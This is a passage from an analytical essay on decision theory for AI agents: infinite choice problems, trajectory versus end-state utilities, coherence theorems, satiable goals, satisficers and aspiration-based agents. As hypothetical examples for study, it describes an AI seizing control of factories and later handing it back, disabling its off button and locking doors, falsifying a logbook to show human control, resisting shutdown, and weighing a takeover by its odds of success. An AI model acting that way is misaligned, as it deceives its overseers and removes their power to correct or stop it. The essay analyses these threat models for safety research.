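Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many numbered pieces, and Eve may take as many as she likes. If she takes infinitely many, she has to leave the Garden, and staying matters more to her than any amount of apple. If she takes only finitely many of the other pieces, taking the first gives her more apple and no penalty. If she takes infinitely many of the others, she loses the Garden anyway, and the first piece still gives her more apple. Either way, she should take the first piece. The same argument applies to every other piece, so she takes them all and loses the Garden.

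Arntzenius and colleagues reject Satan's argument in the case where Eve chooses all the pieces in a single decision. With finitely many pieces, some combination would be best, and it would have to include every piece that is worth taking regardless of what she does with the rest. With infinitely many pieces, there is no best combination, so this reasoning doesn't show that she should take them all. She can take a million pieces and stay in the Garden, although a million and one would have been better.

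Eve is harder to help if she decides about one piece at a time, faster and faster, so that she finishes within an hour. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that rationality requires her to take every piece if she can't commit herself in advance and is sure that no choice affects any later one. To make this easier to accept, they imagine an infinite series of advisers deciding for her in separate cubicles, each about one piece. Adviser 37 can't influence the others, and whatever they do, Eve is better off if he recommends taking piece 37.

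### Ways out

When payoffs have a finite supremum, an agent can sensibly accept a policy that comes close to it. Any agent that stops the wine problem at step 99 or later gets at least 99 percent of the supremum. There is no best shortfall to accept, since a smaller one is always better, but an agent that picks any reasonable shortfall does far better than one that keeps looking for the best. Arntzenius and colleagues compare the choice to the one faced by a donkey between two equally attractive bales of hay. The donkey will go to one of them rather than starve.

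This advice doesn't work if payoffs have no upper limit. If God offers somebody any finite lifespan they name, and every extra year adds the same utility, then no finite lifespan comes close to the supremum. Arntzenius and colleagues give up on saying which choice is rational here and only rank the choices, so that asking for two years is better than asking for one.

A satisficer, which accepts any option that is good enough, would drink the wine once its quality passed some threshold. But the agent with the button was already satisfied with any plan that got the button pressed, and still never pressed it. A low standard only helps if the agent has to meet it by a definite time.

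Eve could also bind herself in advance to take the first million pieces and no more. There would still be no best number to choose, but she would stay in the Garden. The commitment would have to be extraordinarily reliable. As Arntzenius and colleagues point out, if she had an independent one-in-ten-million chance of accidentally taking each later piece, she would take infinitely many with probability 1. A plan she could revise wouldn't help, because after a million pieces she would have the same reason as before to take another.

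Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that the agent's inability to bind itself is to blame for ruin in such cases, not its decision rule. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that this excuse has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and that we should reject it. The excuse is at least less convincing for a designer than for Eve, who has to do the best she can with the abilities she has. A designer whose agent can't bind itself could give it a different rule.

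We could instead insist that rationality requires the best choice even when there isn't one. Every choice about the wine would then be irrational, and drinking it after a thousand years would be no more rational than never drinking it. If we add that some irrational choices are better than others, we get the same ranking that Arntzenius and colleagues recommend under a different label. We could also say that each of Eve's choices is rational but the whole pattern isn't. Arntzenius and colleagues reply that people only face particular decisions, so a rule about the whole pattern would give Eve no reason to refuse any particular piece.

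Finally, we could deny that anyone can wait forever. Arntzenius and colleagues are reluctant to ban infinite cases from decision theory just because they cause trouble. But a real bottle can break, and even a one in a million chance of breakage per year gives the owner a best time to drink it, after about a thousand years.

However, this reply depends on what the owner believes. Suppose she at first thinks it equally likely that the bottle is unbreakable or that it has a 10 percent chance of breaking each year. Her best plan is to drink it after five years. If she forgets about it for 50 years and finds it intact, she will be about 99.5 percent sure that it is unbreakable. Drinking it now is worth 0.980, and waiting a very long time is worth nearly 0.995, so she waits. Like AIXI in a dangerous world, she grows more confident after each year without an accident, and if the bottle is unbreakable,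 waiting will look better than drinking every year from then on.

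## Arguments about what the utility function scores

An agent's long-run behavior depends on whether its utility function scores only how things end or also what happens along the way. The owner of the ever-improving wine cares only about how good it is when she drinks it. If she also enjoyed having an unopened bottle in the cellar, never opening it might be her best plan.

### Two rooms and three utilities

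A robot lives in a house with two rooms, Left and Right. It starts in Left, and at each step it can stay where it is or move to the other room. We could give it any of these utility functions:

- Deadline: 1 if the robot is in Right after step 10, and 0 otherwise.
- Total time: one point for each of the ten steps that ends in Right.
- Alternation: 1 if the robot changes rooms at every step forever, and 0 otherwise.

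In ten steps the robot can take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 routes. Half of them end in Right, so 512 are optimal for the deadline. The robot can do anything for the first nine steps, because Right is never more than one step away. For total time, only one route is optimal, because the robot must go to Right at once and settle there to earn all ten points. Alternation also has a single optimal route, on which the robot never settles.

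The robot loses its freedom before the deadline if moving is unreliable. Suppose each attempt to move has a 10 percent chance of failing, while staying always works. A robot in Left with k steps to go has at best a 1 − 0.1ᵏ chance of reaching Right in time, but a robot already in Right can stay there with certainty. So the robot goes to Right as early as it can and waits, just as it would if it earned a point for each step in Right. If the utility function instead rewards only alternating forever, every policy is optimal, including standing still, because a move will eventually fail and so every policy has zero chance of success.

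A reward that depends only on which room the robot is in can't make it prefer alternating between rooms. The robot can stay in either room, and by the settling proof, staying in the better one is at least as good as alternating. Giving it a point for every move would make it prefer alternating, but that rewards an action.

### Why scoring only the end conflicts with correction

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, calls an agent's preferences "consequentialist" if it chooses actions by the state of the world it expects after they are finished, usually long after. Other preferences can depend on anything, including what happens in the meantime. He thinks consequentialist preferences make an AI powerful, because the best way to accomplish something ambitious is to want a future where it has been accomplished. He thinks they also make the AI dangerous, because many different final goals call for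 the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources and staying switched on.

AI safety researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets people switch it off or change its goals. It's hard to express this as a preference about the end state. Suppose an AI wants there to be many paperclips and people to be in control in ten years' time. It could take control now, run its factories undisturbed for nine years and then hand control back. Suppose the paperclips from this plan score 100 points, while those made by leaving people in control throughout score 60. People are in control at the end of both plans, so an AI that scores only the end state will choose to take control.

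If the utility function also subtracts 10 points for every year in which people are not in control, taking over is worth 100 − 90 = 10 and leaving people in control is still worth 60, so the AI leaves them in control. This penalty depends on whether people stay in control throughout the trajectory, not only on whether they are in control in the final state.

One could reply that preferences over trajectories are still about consequences, since a trajectory is everything that happens. An agent with such preferences can scheme to bring about the trajectory it likes. Suppose a robot loses marks only if somebody presses its off button and it stays on. It could disconnect the button and lock the door so that nobody ever presses the button, and still get full marks.

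People want a robot that would switch off if somebody pressed the button, even if nobody ever does. A score for the actual trajectory can only approximate this, for example by also penalizing disconnected buttons and locked doors, because it doesn't cover what the robot would have done if events had gone differently. This objection seems right. Scoring the trajectory lets a designer reward a robot for leaving people in control, but the designer still has to anticipate the ways a robot could get around the score.

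### Scoring histories can make shutdown rarer

Preferences over trajectories can also make an agent less likely to accept shutdown. Turner and colleagues proved their theorems for Markov decision processes, but the swapping argument behind them applies to any agent that maximizes expected utility when choosing among finitely many gambles over finitely many outcomes. An outcome can be a whole history of observations, and the agent doesn't have to see the full state of the world.

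Suppose a robot first decides whether to press its own off switch. For the next ten steps, its camera shows whichever of two rooms it chooses to be in, or a black picture if it is off. A robot that stays on can produce any of 1,024 recordings, while a robot that switches off can produce only the all-black one. If each possible recording has an independent random value from the same continuous distribution, the all-black recording has a 1 in 1,025 chance of being the best.

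If only the last picture matters, there are just three outcomes, and black is best a third of the time. The chance is also a third if each kind of picture has a random value and the robot adds up the values over the ten steps, because it does best by repeating the picture with the highest value.

The utility could also depend on the commands the robot issues. Suppose a robot that is off still counts as issuing commands, though they have no effect. Each first choice then leads to 1,024 distinct histories, so switching off is best half the time.

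| What the random utility scores | Outcomes if on | Outcomes if off | Chance that off is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last picture | 2 | 1 | 33% |
| Whole recording | 1,024 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Recording and commands | 1,024 | 1,024 | 50% |

If a robot had a random utility function over commands and recordings, its optimal behavior would look like random twitching, whereas with a random utility function over recordings alone, it would almost always stay on. So replacing a utility function over states with one over trajectories doesn't by itself make an agent safer.

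These figures describe goals drawn at random. Thorstad's objection to such counting applies especially strongly here, because nobody would give a robot a goal that assigned unrelated values to a thousand recordings of the same two rooms.

### What choices reveal about a final goal

Unlike the arguments so far, *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* reasons from behavior back to a utility function. It assumes a deterministic world that lasts a fixed number of steps and an agent that values only the final state. If all final states are equally valuable, every policy is optimal, because the agent's choices make no difference to the value it gets. The theorem identifies the policies that are optimal only in this trivial case.

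A robot that always stays in its current room is optimal only if the two rooms, Left and Right, are equally valuable. On the last step it would stay in Left when it could go to Right, so Left must be at least as valuable as Right. By the same reasoning, Right must be at least as valuable as Left. The rooms must also be equally valuable for a robot that always changes rooms to be optimal. Only a robot that ends its last step in the same room, whichever room it was in before, could be pursuing a preference between them.

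The general proof has five steps:

1. Work backward from the end, and give each earlier state the value of the best final state the agent can still reach from it.
2. An optimal policy always moves to a next state with the highest value available.
3. Suppose the agent could reach both X and Y from two different states at the same step, and its policy chooses X from one and Y from the other. Then X and Y must have equal value.
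4. Follow the policy from X to the end, and from Y to the end. The two final states it reaches must also have equal value.
5. Collect all such equalities. If they link every final state to every other, directly or through a chain, then only the trivial values fit the policy.

If the final states aren't all linked, we can group the linked ones, rank the groups by the policy's choices between them, and use each group's rank as the value of its states. The policy is optimal for these values, which aren't all equal.

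An agent that settles doesn't necessarily have a goal about the final state. If a robot stays wherever we put it, its behavior gives no evidence of such a goal. It could have one if it ends up in the state Right from every starting point.

The theorem depends on the agent getting no reward before the final state. If we can freely choose rewards for earlier steps, any policy is optimal for some choice of rewards, because we can reward the agent enough at each step for doing what the policy does. For example, the robot that always stays put could be earning a point each time it stays. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* therefore treats coherence as a test of whether an agent is optimizing something far from its current decision. An agent that fails the test may still be maximizing something more immediate.

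The post's main caveat is that the theorem involves no uncertainty, and the proof fails if the agent can't see which state it is in. Exact optimality matters less, because if a nearly optimal policy makes inconsistent choices, the final states must have nearly equal values. The theorem also assumes that value depends on the final state and derives which choices are consistent with that, so it doesn't show that advanced agents will care about final states.

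### Any behavior maximizes some utility

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that sufficiently optimized agents will appear coherent, because optimization removes behavior that predictably wastes what the agent values. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (Ngo, 2019) examines a standard example, in which a traveler pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. She has wasted $150 if she cares only about which city she is in, but not if she likes round trips.

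Ngo largely endorses a general objection from Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher. Whatever an agent does, some utility function gives the highest score to exactly those trajectories in which it does that. For example, a robot that wiggles its arm forever maximizes a utility function that is 1 if it wiggles at every step and 0 otherwise. So if we know only that an agent maximizes some utility function over trajectories, we can't predict whether it will settle, cycle or wiggle its arm.

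Ngo adds that no coherence theorem requires an agent to care about states instead of trajectories, and that some reasonable goals concern trajectories. Suppose an author wants at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. The state of the world at any single moment doesn't contain enough information to determine whether she has succeeded, because the records of earlier readers may be lost or false. Ngo later wrote that he was no longer confident in the two definitions of coherence he had used, but stood by the general argument.

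The coherence argument can be defended in two ways. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's reasoning is technically sound but holds that it overlooks an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that coherence still pushes agents toward consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely. This claim is weaker than saying that coherence proves agents are goal-directed, and much more plausible.

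Another common defense is that the utilities in Shah's construction are absurdly complicated, and that simple ones still predict something. This is partly true in the two-room house, where a simple utility can give a strong prediction. If the robot's utility is the sum of a fixed reward for each step in Left and a different fixed reward for each step in Right, only two of the 1,024 routes can be optimal: staying in Left, or going to Right and staying there.

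Simplicity also rules out some agents that take an arbitrary action for each possible history. A robot that sees one of two pictures at each of 300 steps has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible histories. No machine could store an arbitrary action for each, since the observable universe has only around 10⁸⁰ atoms.

But "change rooms at every step" and "always wiggle your arm" are also short descriptions. The strong prediction came from assuming that the utility adds up rewards for rooms, which simplicity alone doesn't justify. A simple machine, such as a motor connected to a random number generator, can also behave in a complicated way.

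It also matters whether a utility function merely describes a machine or the machine uses it to plan. A motor that wiggles an arm and a planner that maximizes the number of wiggles would look the same until somebody reached for the plug. Then the planner would protect its power supply, while the motor would not react. We can still describe the motor with a utility function, because we can always write one that assigns the highest score to being unplugged at exactly that time.

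The case for expecting goal-directed AI has to rest on how people build it, not on a theorem about coherence. Companies train AI systems to get results, and a system that wastes resources by going in circles will usually score badly. This is a good reason to expect advanced AIs to care about outcomes.

### Putting the past into the state

The distinction between states and trajectories depends on what we include in the state. Suppose the two-room robot's state includes a full record of where it has been, so that after three steps it might be "Left, Right, Left, Right". If the world has a fixed last step, we can then turn any utility over trajectories into a utility over final states by giving each final state the value of the trajectory it records. A preference for alternating rooms for ten steps becomes a preference for one final state over the other 1,023.

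An endless trajectory has no final state, but we can often reward the robot at each step based on its record so far. To favor alternation, we can give the robot 1 point per step until it first fails to alternate, and nothing afterward. With discounting, only a robot that alternates forever gets the maximum total reward. This doesn't work for every goal. If the robot must visit Right infinitely often, no finite record shows whether it has succeeded or failed, and no discounted reward makes exactly the successful trajectories optimal.

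If each state stores the past, no state ever recurs. A robot waiting in Right moves from a state that records five visits to one that records six, then seven. No state is a 1-cycle, and because the number of states has no limit, the argument that every path ends in a loop no longer applies. By the strict definition, no agent in such a world ever settles.

Ngo makes a similar point about the real world. The traveler who returns to San Francisco is older and has new memories, so she isn't in the same state as when she left. Likewise, someone who refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later isn't necessarily inconsistent, because the second time she remembers having refused. We normally ignore such differences, but no coherence theorem requires an agent to ignore them.

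To say that an agent has settled, then, we need a coarser description that groups many full states together, such as all those in which the robot is in Right. The agent settles, relative to that description, if it stays in one group from some moment on. We can apply the settling proof to the groups if two conditions hold:

1. All the full states in a group carry the same reward.
2. The present group and the action together determine the next group.

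Grouping by room meets both conditions if the robot earns a point for each step in Right. It doesn't if the robot earns a point for each change of room, because the robot then earns a point for arriving in Right but not for staying there. Grouping by room and last action would meet both conditions, but the robot then couldn't stay in a rewarded group, just as the robot that earned points for putting toys away couldn't.

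A short summary of the past is often enough to score a trajectory. Suppose a robot gets the highest utility for spending exactly one step in Right in total. We need to record only which room it is in and whether it has spent zero, one or more steps in Right, which takes five states. The best plan is to enter Right, leave on the next step and stay in Left forever. This robot settles even though its utility scores the whole trajectory.

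People have to choose the description, just as they have to decide whether a room with a spinning fan is changing. Ngo concludes that saying optimized agents appear coherent is only meaningful relative to features that humans consider important, and he argues that the formal theorems no longer support the claim once it is qualified this way. The claim that optimal agents settle is in a little better position, because we can at least use the two conditions to check whether a description is too coarse for the proof.

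A record in a mathematical model is always correct, but a physical record can be wrong. If an AI's utility depends on what a logbook contains in ten years, and the AI can edit the logbook, it could take control of the factories and write that people were in charge throughout. If nobody can alter the logbook, the AI behaves as if it cared about the events themselves. One could object that the laws of physics appear to be reversible, so the exact present state of the universe determines the past. Ngo sets this aside because he doesn't think our expectations about advanced AI should depend on such low-level features of physics.

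### The dispute over what advanced AIs will care about

In 2025 Byrnes argued that a superintelligent AI would probably have some preferences about the distant future but could also have other kinds. He called this "impure consequentialism" and contrasted it with a view he attributed to Yudkowsky and others, that such an AI would by default care only about future outcomes. He considered three arguments for that view.

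The first is competition between AIs, since those that care only about outcomes might defeat the rest. Byrnes replies that an AI doesn't have to care only about outcomes to win. The mathematician John von Neumann, like all humans, cared about more than outcomes, but an AI equivalent to a million very fast copies of him could probably stop any rival from ever being built.

Competition could also occur within a single AI, with its preferences about outcomes gradually suppressing its other preferences as it reflects. Byrnes thinks this is probably wrong, though he is less sure. An AI might use all its intelligence to satisfy those other preferences, as a person does who sincerely wants to be a good friend. People who make the argument often picture the other preferences instead as rules that the AI follows grudgingly while it looks for loopholes.

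The argument from training worries Byrnes more. Training favors whatever earns the most reward, and in the limit that may be an AI that explicitly pursues reward as an outcome. If rewards are based on how an AI behaves, it earns the same reward for not doing bad things as for not getting caught doing them. Byrnes believes the human brain produces compassion with a different kind of reward, which researchers might learn to imitate, but he says nobody yet knows how to write a safe reward function for the kind of AI he expects.

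*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence) gives another reason to expect preferences about the future. If an AI accomplishes impressive feats, something must explain how it finds the right actions. According to the essay, there are only two workable explanations, one of which is that the AI wants certain things to happen and searches for actions that bring them about. This is a strong argument that very capable AIs will have some preferences about outcomes, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of preferences.

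Some readers objected that Byrnes had misread Yudkowsky, who they thought expects AIs to have utilities over whole histories of the world. On this reading, the distant future dominates an AI's plans only because value adds up over time and most of that time is in the distant future. Byrnes added a note saying he might have misread Yudkowsky. Much of the disagreement was about what Yudkowsky believes, and both sides accepted that an advanced AI could care about more than the final outcome.

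A more substantial objection was that an AI might build its own successors, and an AI that objects only to murders it commits has no direct reason to make its successors object to committing murder. An AI that wants more people to be alive does have a reason to give its successors that goal, because a successor without it would produce a worse world.

This is a good argument against relying on rules about the agent's own acts, but not against preferences over trajectories in general. "People stay in control throughout" is a condition on the world, and a successor that seized control would violate it just as the original AI would. The harder problem, which the critics also raised, is to state such a preference precisely enough to check what an agent would do to satisfy it. In the paperclip example, we subtracted 10 points for every year without human control and assumed everyone could agree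 which years those were.

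## Arguments about goals that can be fully met

An agent whose goal can be fully met, such as a robot built to paint one car red, may still have good reasons to keep acting after it has met that goal. Some people hope to make AI systems safe by giving them goals of this kind rather than open-ended ones, such as making as many paperclips as possible, because it seems natural to expect an agent that can finish its job to do so and stop.

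### Having a limit and having enough

A utility function is bounded if no outcome scores above some fixed number. A satiable goal is bounded, and the agent can also reach the top score, after which nothing can raise it. Ramsey's bliss could be a level that is reached or one that is only approached.

Suppose an agent's utility from having w dollars is 1 − e^(−0.01w). Then $100 gives a utility of about 0.632, $500 gives 0.993 and $1,000 gives 0.99995. No sum reaches the ceiling of 1, so the agent will always take another free dollar. A second agent has a utility of w/1,000 up to $1,000 and 1 above that, so it is indifferent to getting a 1,001st dollar.

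The agent that never has enough may still stop first. Suppose the effort of earning a dollar lowers either agent's utility by 0.0001 points. The agent that never has enough stops at about $460, because another dollar would add less utility than the effort takes away. The other agent gains 0.001 points from each dollar up to $1,000, so it continues until it has $1,000.

A ceiling also changes which risks an agent will take. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to value resources roughly according to the first formula. Such an AI would prefer $500 for certain to a 50 percent chance of any larger sum, because the gamble's expected utility is at most 0.5. It would even prefer a 51 percent chance of $394 to a 50 percent chance of the whole universe. People could therefore pay a misaligned AI not to rebel, if it thought payment was more likely than a successful rebellion. If its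 utility had no ceiling, a large enough prize would always outweigh the payment.

An agent near its maximum utility has little to gain from a larger reward, but it may have a lot to gain from a more certain one.

### How doubt keeps an agent busy

An agent has just done a job worth 1 point if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. It thinks there is a 1 percent chance that it failed. Each time it checks its work and repairs any fault it finds, it halves that chance.

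This goal is satiable because success has utility 1 and no outcome has more. But the agent maximizes expected utility, which here is the probability of success, and it can keep raising that probability without ever reaching 1. Because the agent is never certain of success, its satiable goal works like one whose utility has an upper limit that it can't reach.

The kth check adds 0.01 × 0.5ᵏ to the probability of success. The first adds 0.005, the sixth about 0.00016 and the seventh about 0.00008. If checking carries no penalty, the agent never stops, for the same reason as the robot that looked for a toy under the bed. Unlike the owner of the ever-improving wine, it loses nothing by going on forever. If each check loses the agent 0.0001 points, it stops after six, leaving a 0.016 percent chance of failure.

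Assuming that each check halves the remaining doubt is generous, since later checks often repeat earlier ones. Suppose k checks leave 1/(k + 1) of the original doubt, so that one check leaves half of it, two leave a third and three leave a quarter. If each check takes little effort, the agent then makes far more checks than it would under halving.

| Cost of a check | Checks if each halves the doubt | Checks if k of them leave 1/(k + 1) of it |
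|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.000001 | 13 | 99 |
| 10⁻¹² | 33 | 99,999 |

Doubt gives an agent a reason to keep acting only if acting can reduce the doubt. Suppose half of the possible failures can't be detected by any check. With a penalty of 0.0001 points per check, the agent stops after five checks, even though it still puts the chance of failure at just over 0.5 percent. A clever agent might look for a new kind of check, though.

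### Three routes to endless activity

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that a superintelligent AI would probably never be content to leave people alone, because one of its many goals might have no limit, it might never be certain that it had met a goal, or it might want to defend something until the end of time. They think that even an AI that only wanted a particular car to be red could probably find ways to use extra energy, by becoming more certain of the color and building defenses against anyone who might paint the car blue.

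To explain how one limitless goal can dominate, they compare the desire for oxygen with the desire to improve the world. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but people with enough air don't stockpile oxygen canisters. The desire to improve the world has no such limit, so the two desires added together have no limit either.

This is correct if an agent's preferences add together and it loses no utility by acting. Suppose an AI gets 99 points for meeting a satiable goal, plus 0.01 points for each star it controls. Once it has the 99 points, it can raise its score only by controlling more stars. But if its utility is the lower of the two scores instead of their sum, it can never exceed 99, and the AI gains nothing from controlling more than 9,900 stars. Yudkowsky and Soares make the usual assumption that preferences add, but a trained system's preferences might combine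 in some other way.

They also argue that the messier an AI's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one is hard or impossible to satisfy. If each of 100 preferences independently had a 95 percent chance of being satiable, the chance that all were would be only 0.6 percent. The independence assumption is the weak point, because if training made an AI care only about the task in front of it, all its preferences might end with the task.

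An AI with a goal that can never be fully met could still be cautious if its other goals are easy to satisfy. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (Alex Mallen, 2026) argues that developers should consider granting an AI's easily satisfied preferences, such as a desire for high scores from a grader, as long as they don't catch it behaving dangerously. Mallen considers an AI whose motives are 90 percent easy to satisfy and 10 percent ambitious. Satisfying the easy ones leaves the ambitious ones to guide its behavior, which can be a reason not to do it. But the AI would still want to avoid being caught, because it would lose what it already has.

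For example, suppose the easily met wishes are worth 90 points and the ambitious ones 10, and that a successful takeover brings the AI all 100 points while a failed one leaves it with nothing. An AI that already has the 90 points should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 90 percent, whereas an AI with no points to lose should attempt one if it has any chance at all. Mallen accepts that meeting the easy wishes would not protect against AIs vastly more powerful than humanity.

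It may be hard to find out what would satisfy an AI. Mallen offered Claude Opus 4.6 a choice between a $50 donation to charity and a 90 percent chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. The model generally denied having such preferences, and in one of two trials it declined both options.

How long doubt keeps an agent checking its goal depends on what else the agent could do with its resources. An AI that cares only about the red car has no other use for a galaxy, so it loses nothing by using one for inspections. An AI with many goals needs that energy for its other goals too. It will probably stop checking the car fairly soon, but only because it can use the energy better elsewhere.

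*What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals?* (2026) rejects as unrealistic the idea that uncertainty would lead to such goals, because current models do a job well enough and stop, apparently without trying to minimize their uncertainty. A reply to the post attributes this mostly to limited capabilities, such as trouble with long contexts, and predicts that a more capable model with the same values would maximize. Both could be right about the models they describe. A model may stop because its goal requires nothing more or because it can't do anything useful by continuing, and we can't tell which just by watching it stop.

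An agent has reason to defend an achievement forever only if its utility depends on that achievement at all future times. If the car only has to be red at noon on Friday, a guard is useless after that. Suppose instead that the agent earns 1 point for every year the car is red, with a discount factor of 0.95 per year, and that each year there is a 1 percent chance that somebody permanently repaints it. An unguarded car is then worth about 16.8 points and a perfectly guarded one is worth 20, so the agent will give up as much as 0.16 points a year for a perfect guard.

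Yudkowsky and Soares imagine the AI preparing for aliens who might arrive millions of years from now. Even with a discount factor of 0.9999 per year, a point lost a million years from now counts for about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ points today. Such a distant threat matters only to an agent that barely discounts the future or gives up almost nothing to build defenses. Defenses can also provoke people who would otherwise have left the car alone.

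A satiable AI could still be harmful. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that it might need a whole solar system before it had enough, and that it would start collecting resources on Earth. It might also see people as a threat because they could build a rival.

### Satisficers

A designer could also build an agent that accepts less than the best. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) considers a satisficer whose utility rises with every paperclip but that is satisfied once it expects at least nine. When it is 90 percent sure that it has made ten, it can stop making paperclips and doesn't need to keep recounting the ones it has.

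Armstrong argues that if this agent can rewrite its own code, it has an easy way to meet its target, which is to turn itself into a maximizer. A maximizer always takes the action with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes takes another. So, unless others punish the agent for being a maximizer,

expected utility with a maximizer ≥ expected utility with a satisficer.

If a complicated plan would meet a satisficer's target, it may be simpler for the satisficer to become a maximizer and let the maximizer carry out the plan. Armstrong concludes that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers unless we find a very good way to ban such tricks.

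The argument supports a weaker claim than the title. A satisficer that already expects nine paperclips has no reason either to become a maximizer or to avoid becoming one, because all options that meet the target are equally good to it. The definition of a satisficer doesn't determine which of these options it picks.

A commenter on the post found a case where a satisficer does have a reason to turn itself into a maximizer. Sally, a satisficer who wants an expected nine paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses those, she gets ten. Sally knows that as a satisficer she would accept the nine, so she expects only 8.5. As a maximizer she would hold out for ten and expect nine, so she rewrites herself as one. She wouldn't need to if she could commit to a complete plan at the start, but then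 she would be acting like a maximizer anyway.

Another objection is that a satisficer may already be a maximizer. If we define it as an agent that wants at least nine paperclips, we can give it a utility of 1 for nine or more and 0 for fewer, and it then maximizes its chance of getting at least nine. Armstrong's satisficer is different because its target is an expected number. Given a choice between nine paperclips for certain and a 1 percent chance of 1,000, the first agent would take the nine. Armstrong's satisficer, with a target of nine, would accept either option, because the gamble yields ten paperclips on average.

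| Agent | Value of the gamble | Value of nine for certain | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes expected paperclips | 10 | 9 | Gamble |
| Is content with an expected nine | 10 | 9 | Either |
| Maximizes the chance of at least nine | 0.01 | 1 | Nine for certain |

The agent in the bottom row is much more sensible about gambles, but it has the same problem as the agent that kept checking its work. It won't settle for a 90 percent chance of success if it can get 91. Armstrong accepted that such agents are maximizers and thought the remaining dispute was about words. But the choice of definition matters a lot for whether the agent stops.

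We might try to make Armstrong's version more reliable by requiring that its expected utility never fall below the target again. According to a reply in the same discussion, such an agent would blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the target, because it could then receive no evidence that would lower its expected utility. The agent would settle, but it would no longer look after the paperclips.

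A satisficer could also do harm after meeting its goal. Suppose it wants ten paperclips and builds an automatic factory to make them. The factory keeps running after the tenth, and the satisficer has no reason to turn it off because its goal is still met with extra paperclips. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, another part of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with a lazy person who gets the chance to create a much harder-working servant. *Can we just make it lazy?* adds that a lazy AI wouldn't mind curing its own laziness if doing so took little enough effort.

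They predict that training an AI not to overdo things would produce only a superficial fix, which would fail as the AI became superintelligent. They argue mainly that pushing hard toward a goal is a simpler and more stable way to plan than a restrained approach, in which the AI must push only a little, avoid building anything that pushes harder, and not try too hard to get the amount exactly right. This is a plausible guess about what training would produce, but they don't prove it. The point about helpers is stronger because it follows directly from the satisficer's indifference.

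### Costs, deadlines and penalties

Even a small penalty stopped the agent that was checking its work. *Laziness in AI* discusses making an AI prefer plans that use less energy, or plans that take less computation to find, which might also be easier for people to understand. But the penalty has to apply no matter who does the work. If an agent loses 0.0001 points for each of its own checks but nothing for a helper's, it will build a helper that checks forever.

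A deadline removes the need for permanent defenses. If only the color of the car at noon on Friday counts, no later event can change the score. The agent may still use enormous resources before noon, and it may continue afterward if it isn't sure its clock is right. Even an agent that is sure the deadline has passed is only indifferent, so it could keep its defenses or take them down. Engineers can write a deadline into a utility function, but a goal that a model picks up in training, such as solving a math problem, doesn't necessarily have one.

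Designers could also subtract points for side effects. This works better with a satiable goal than with a limitless one. After six checks, all further checks combined would add less than 0.00016 points, so if turning a forest into inspection equipment carries a penalty of even 0.001, the agent will leave the forest alone. With a limitless goal, some project could always be large enough to outweigh the penalty. The penalty should cover only the agent's own side effects. Otherwise the agent might resist everyone else's changes, a problem that Amodei and colleagues raised.

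### Aiming at a target instead of a maximum

Some researchers would give up maximizing altogether. They design "aspiration-based" agents, which try to make an expected total equal to a target, neither less nor more. In the simplest version, the world lasts a limited number of steps and the agent knows the probabilities. It passes the target from step to step as follows:

1. Working backward from the end, it calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it could get from each state and after each action.
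2. It gives every available action a target of its own, as close to the present target as that action's range allows.
3. It picks one action with a target at or below the present one and another with a target at or above it. It then chooses between them at random, with odds that make their average equal the present target.
4. After acting, it subtracts anything it has just earned and sets its next target at the same relative position within the new range.

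Suppose a robot's target is to bring back 9 logs from a shed that is equally likely to hold 20 or 10. It can bring back any number up to what the shed holds, so the expected number can be anywhere from 0 to 15, and 9 is 60 percent of the way up that range. The robot keeps its target at 60 percent once it sees what the shed holds, so its new target is 12 if it finds 20 logs and 6 if it finds 10, which still averages 9.

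This works in general. Suppose an action has a range from L to H and a target of L + λ(H − L), where λ is the target's relative position in the range. If the next state has a range from L′ to H′, counting any reward on the way, its target is L′ + λ(H′ − L′). Over the possible next states, the average of L′ is L and the average of H′ is H, so the average of the new targets equals the old target. Repeating this argument from the last step back to the first proves that the agent meets any target within its initial range.

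Extreme behavior can still produce a moderate average. A robot could also average nine logs by bringing home 1,000 with a probability of 0.009 and none otherwise. But usually many policies meet the same target, whereas few reach a maximum, so designers have room to choose a moderate one. To do so, they need to look more than one step ahead. Suppose a robot has a week to collect 12 logs, can fetch or return up to five a day, and always makes the smallest change that keeps the target within reach. It does nothing for four days, fetches two logs on the fifth, and then has to fetch five on each of the last two.

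A target also stops the endless checking. If the agent that doubted its work aims for a success probability of exactly 99.9 percent, it makes three checks, then a fourth with a probability of 40 percent, and stops even if checking carries no penalty. If the designer accepts anything from 99.8 to 99.9 percent, three checks are enough. Armstrong's argument fails here too, because becoming a maximizer would overshoot the target. A commenter on that post made the same point with an agent that is satisfied only if it expects between eight and 11 paperclips.

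Such an agent doesn't have to stop acting once it reaches its target. With two days left, it could fetch five logs and put them back, and the total would still be right. It could also build a helper that maximizes if it expected the total to come out right anyway, so designers would need a separate rule against getting others to maximize. The proof applies to a decision rule that programmers write by hand. A company that trains a model to get results has no such rule to inspect, and would have to test whether the model aims at a target or at a maximum.

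## Arguments about agents that control their own reward or input

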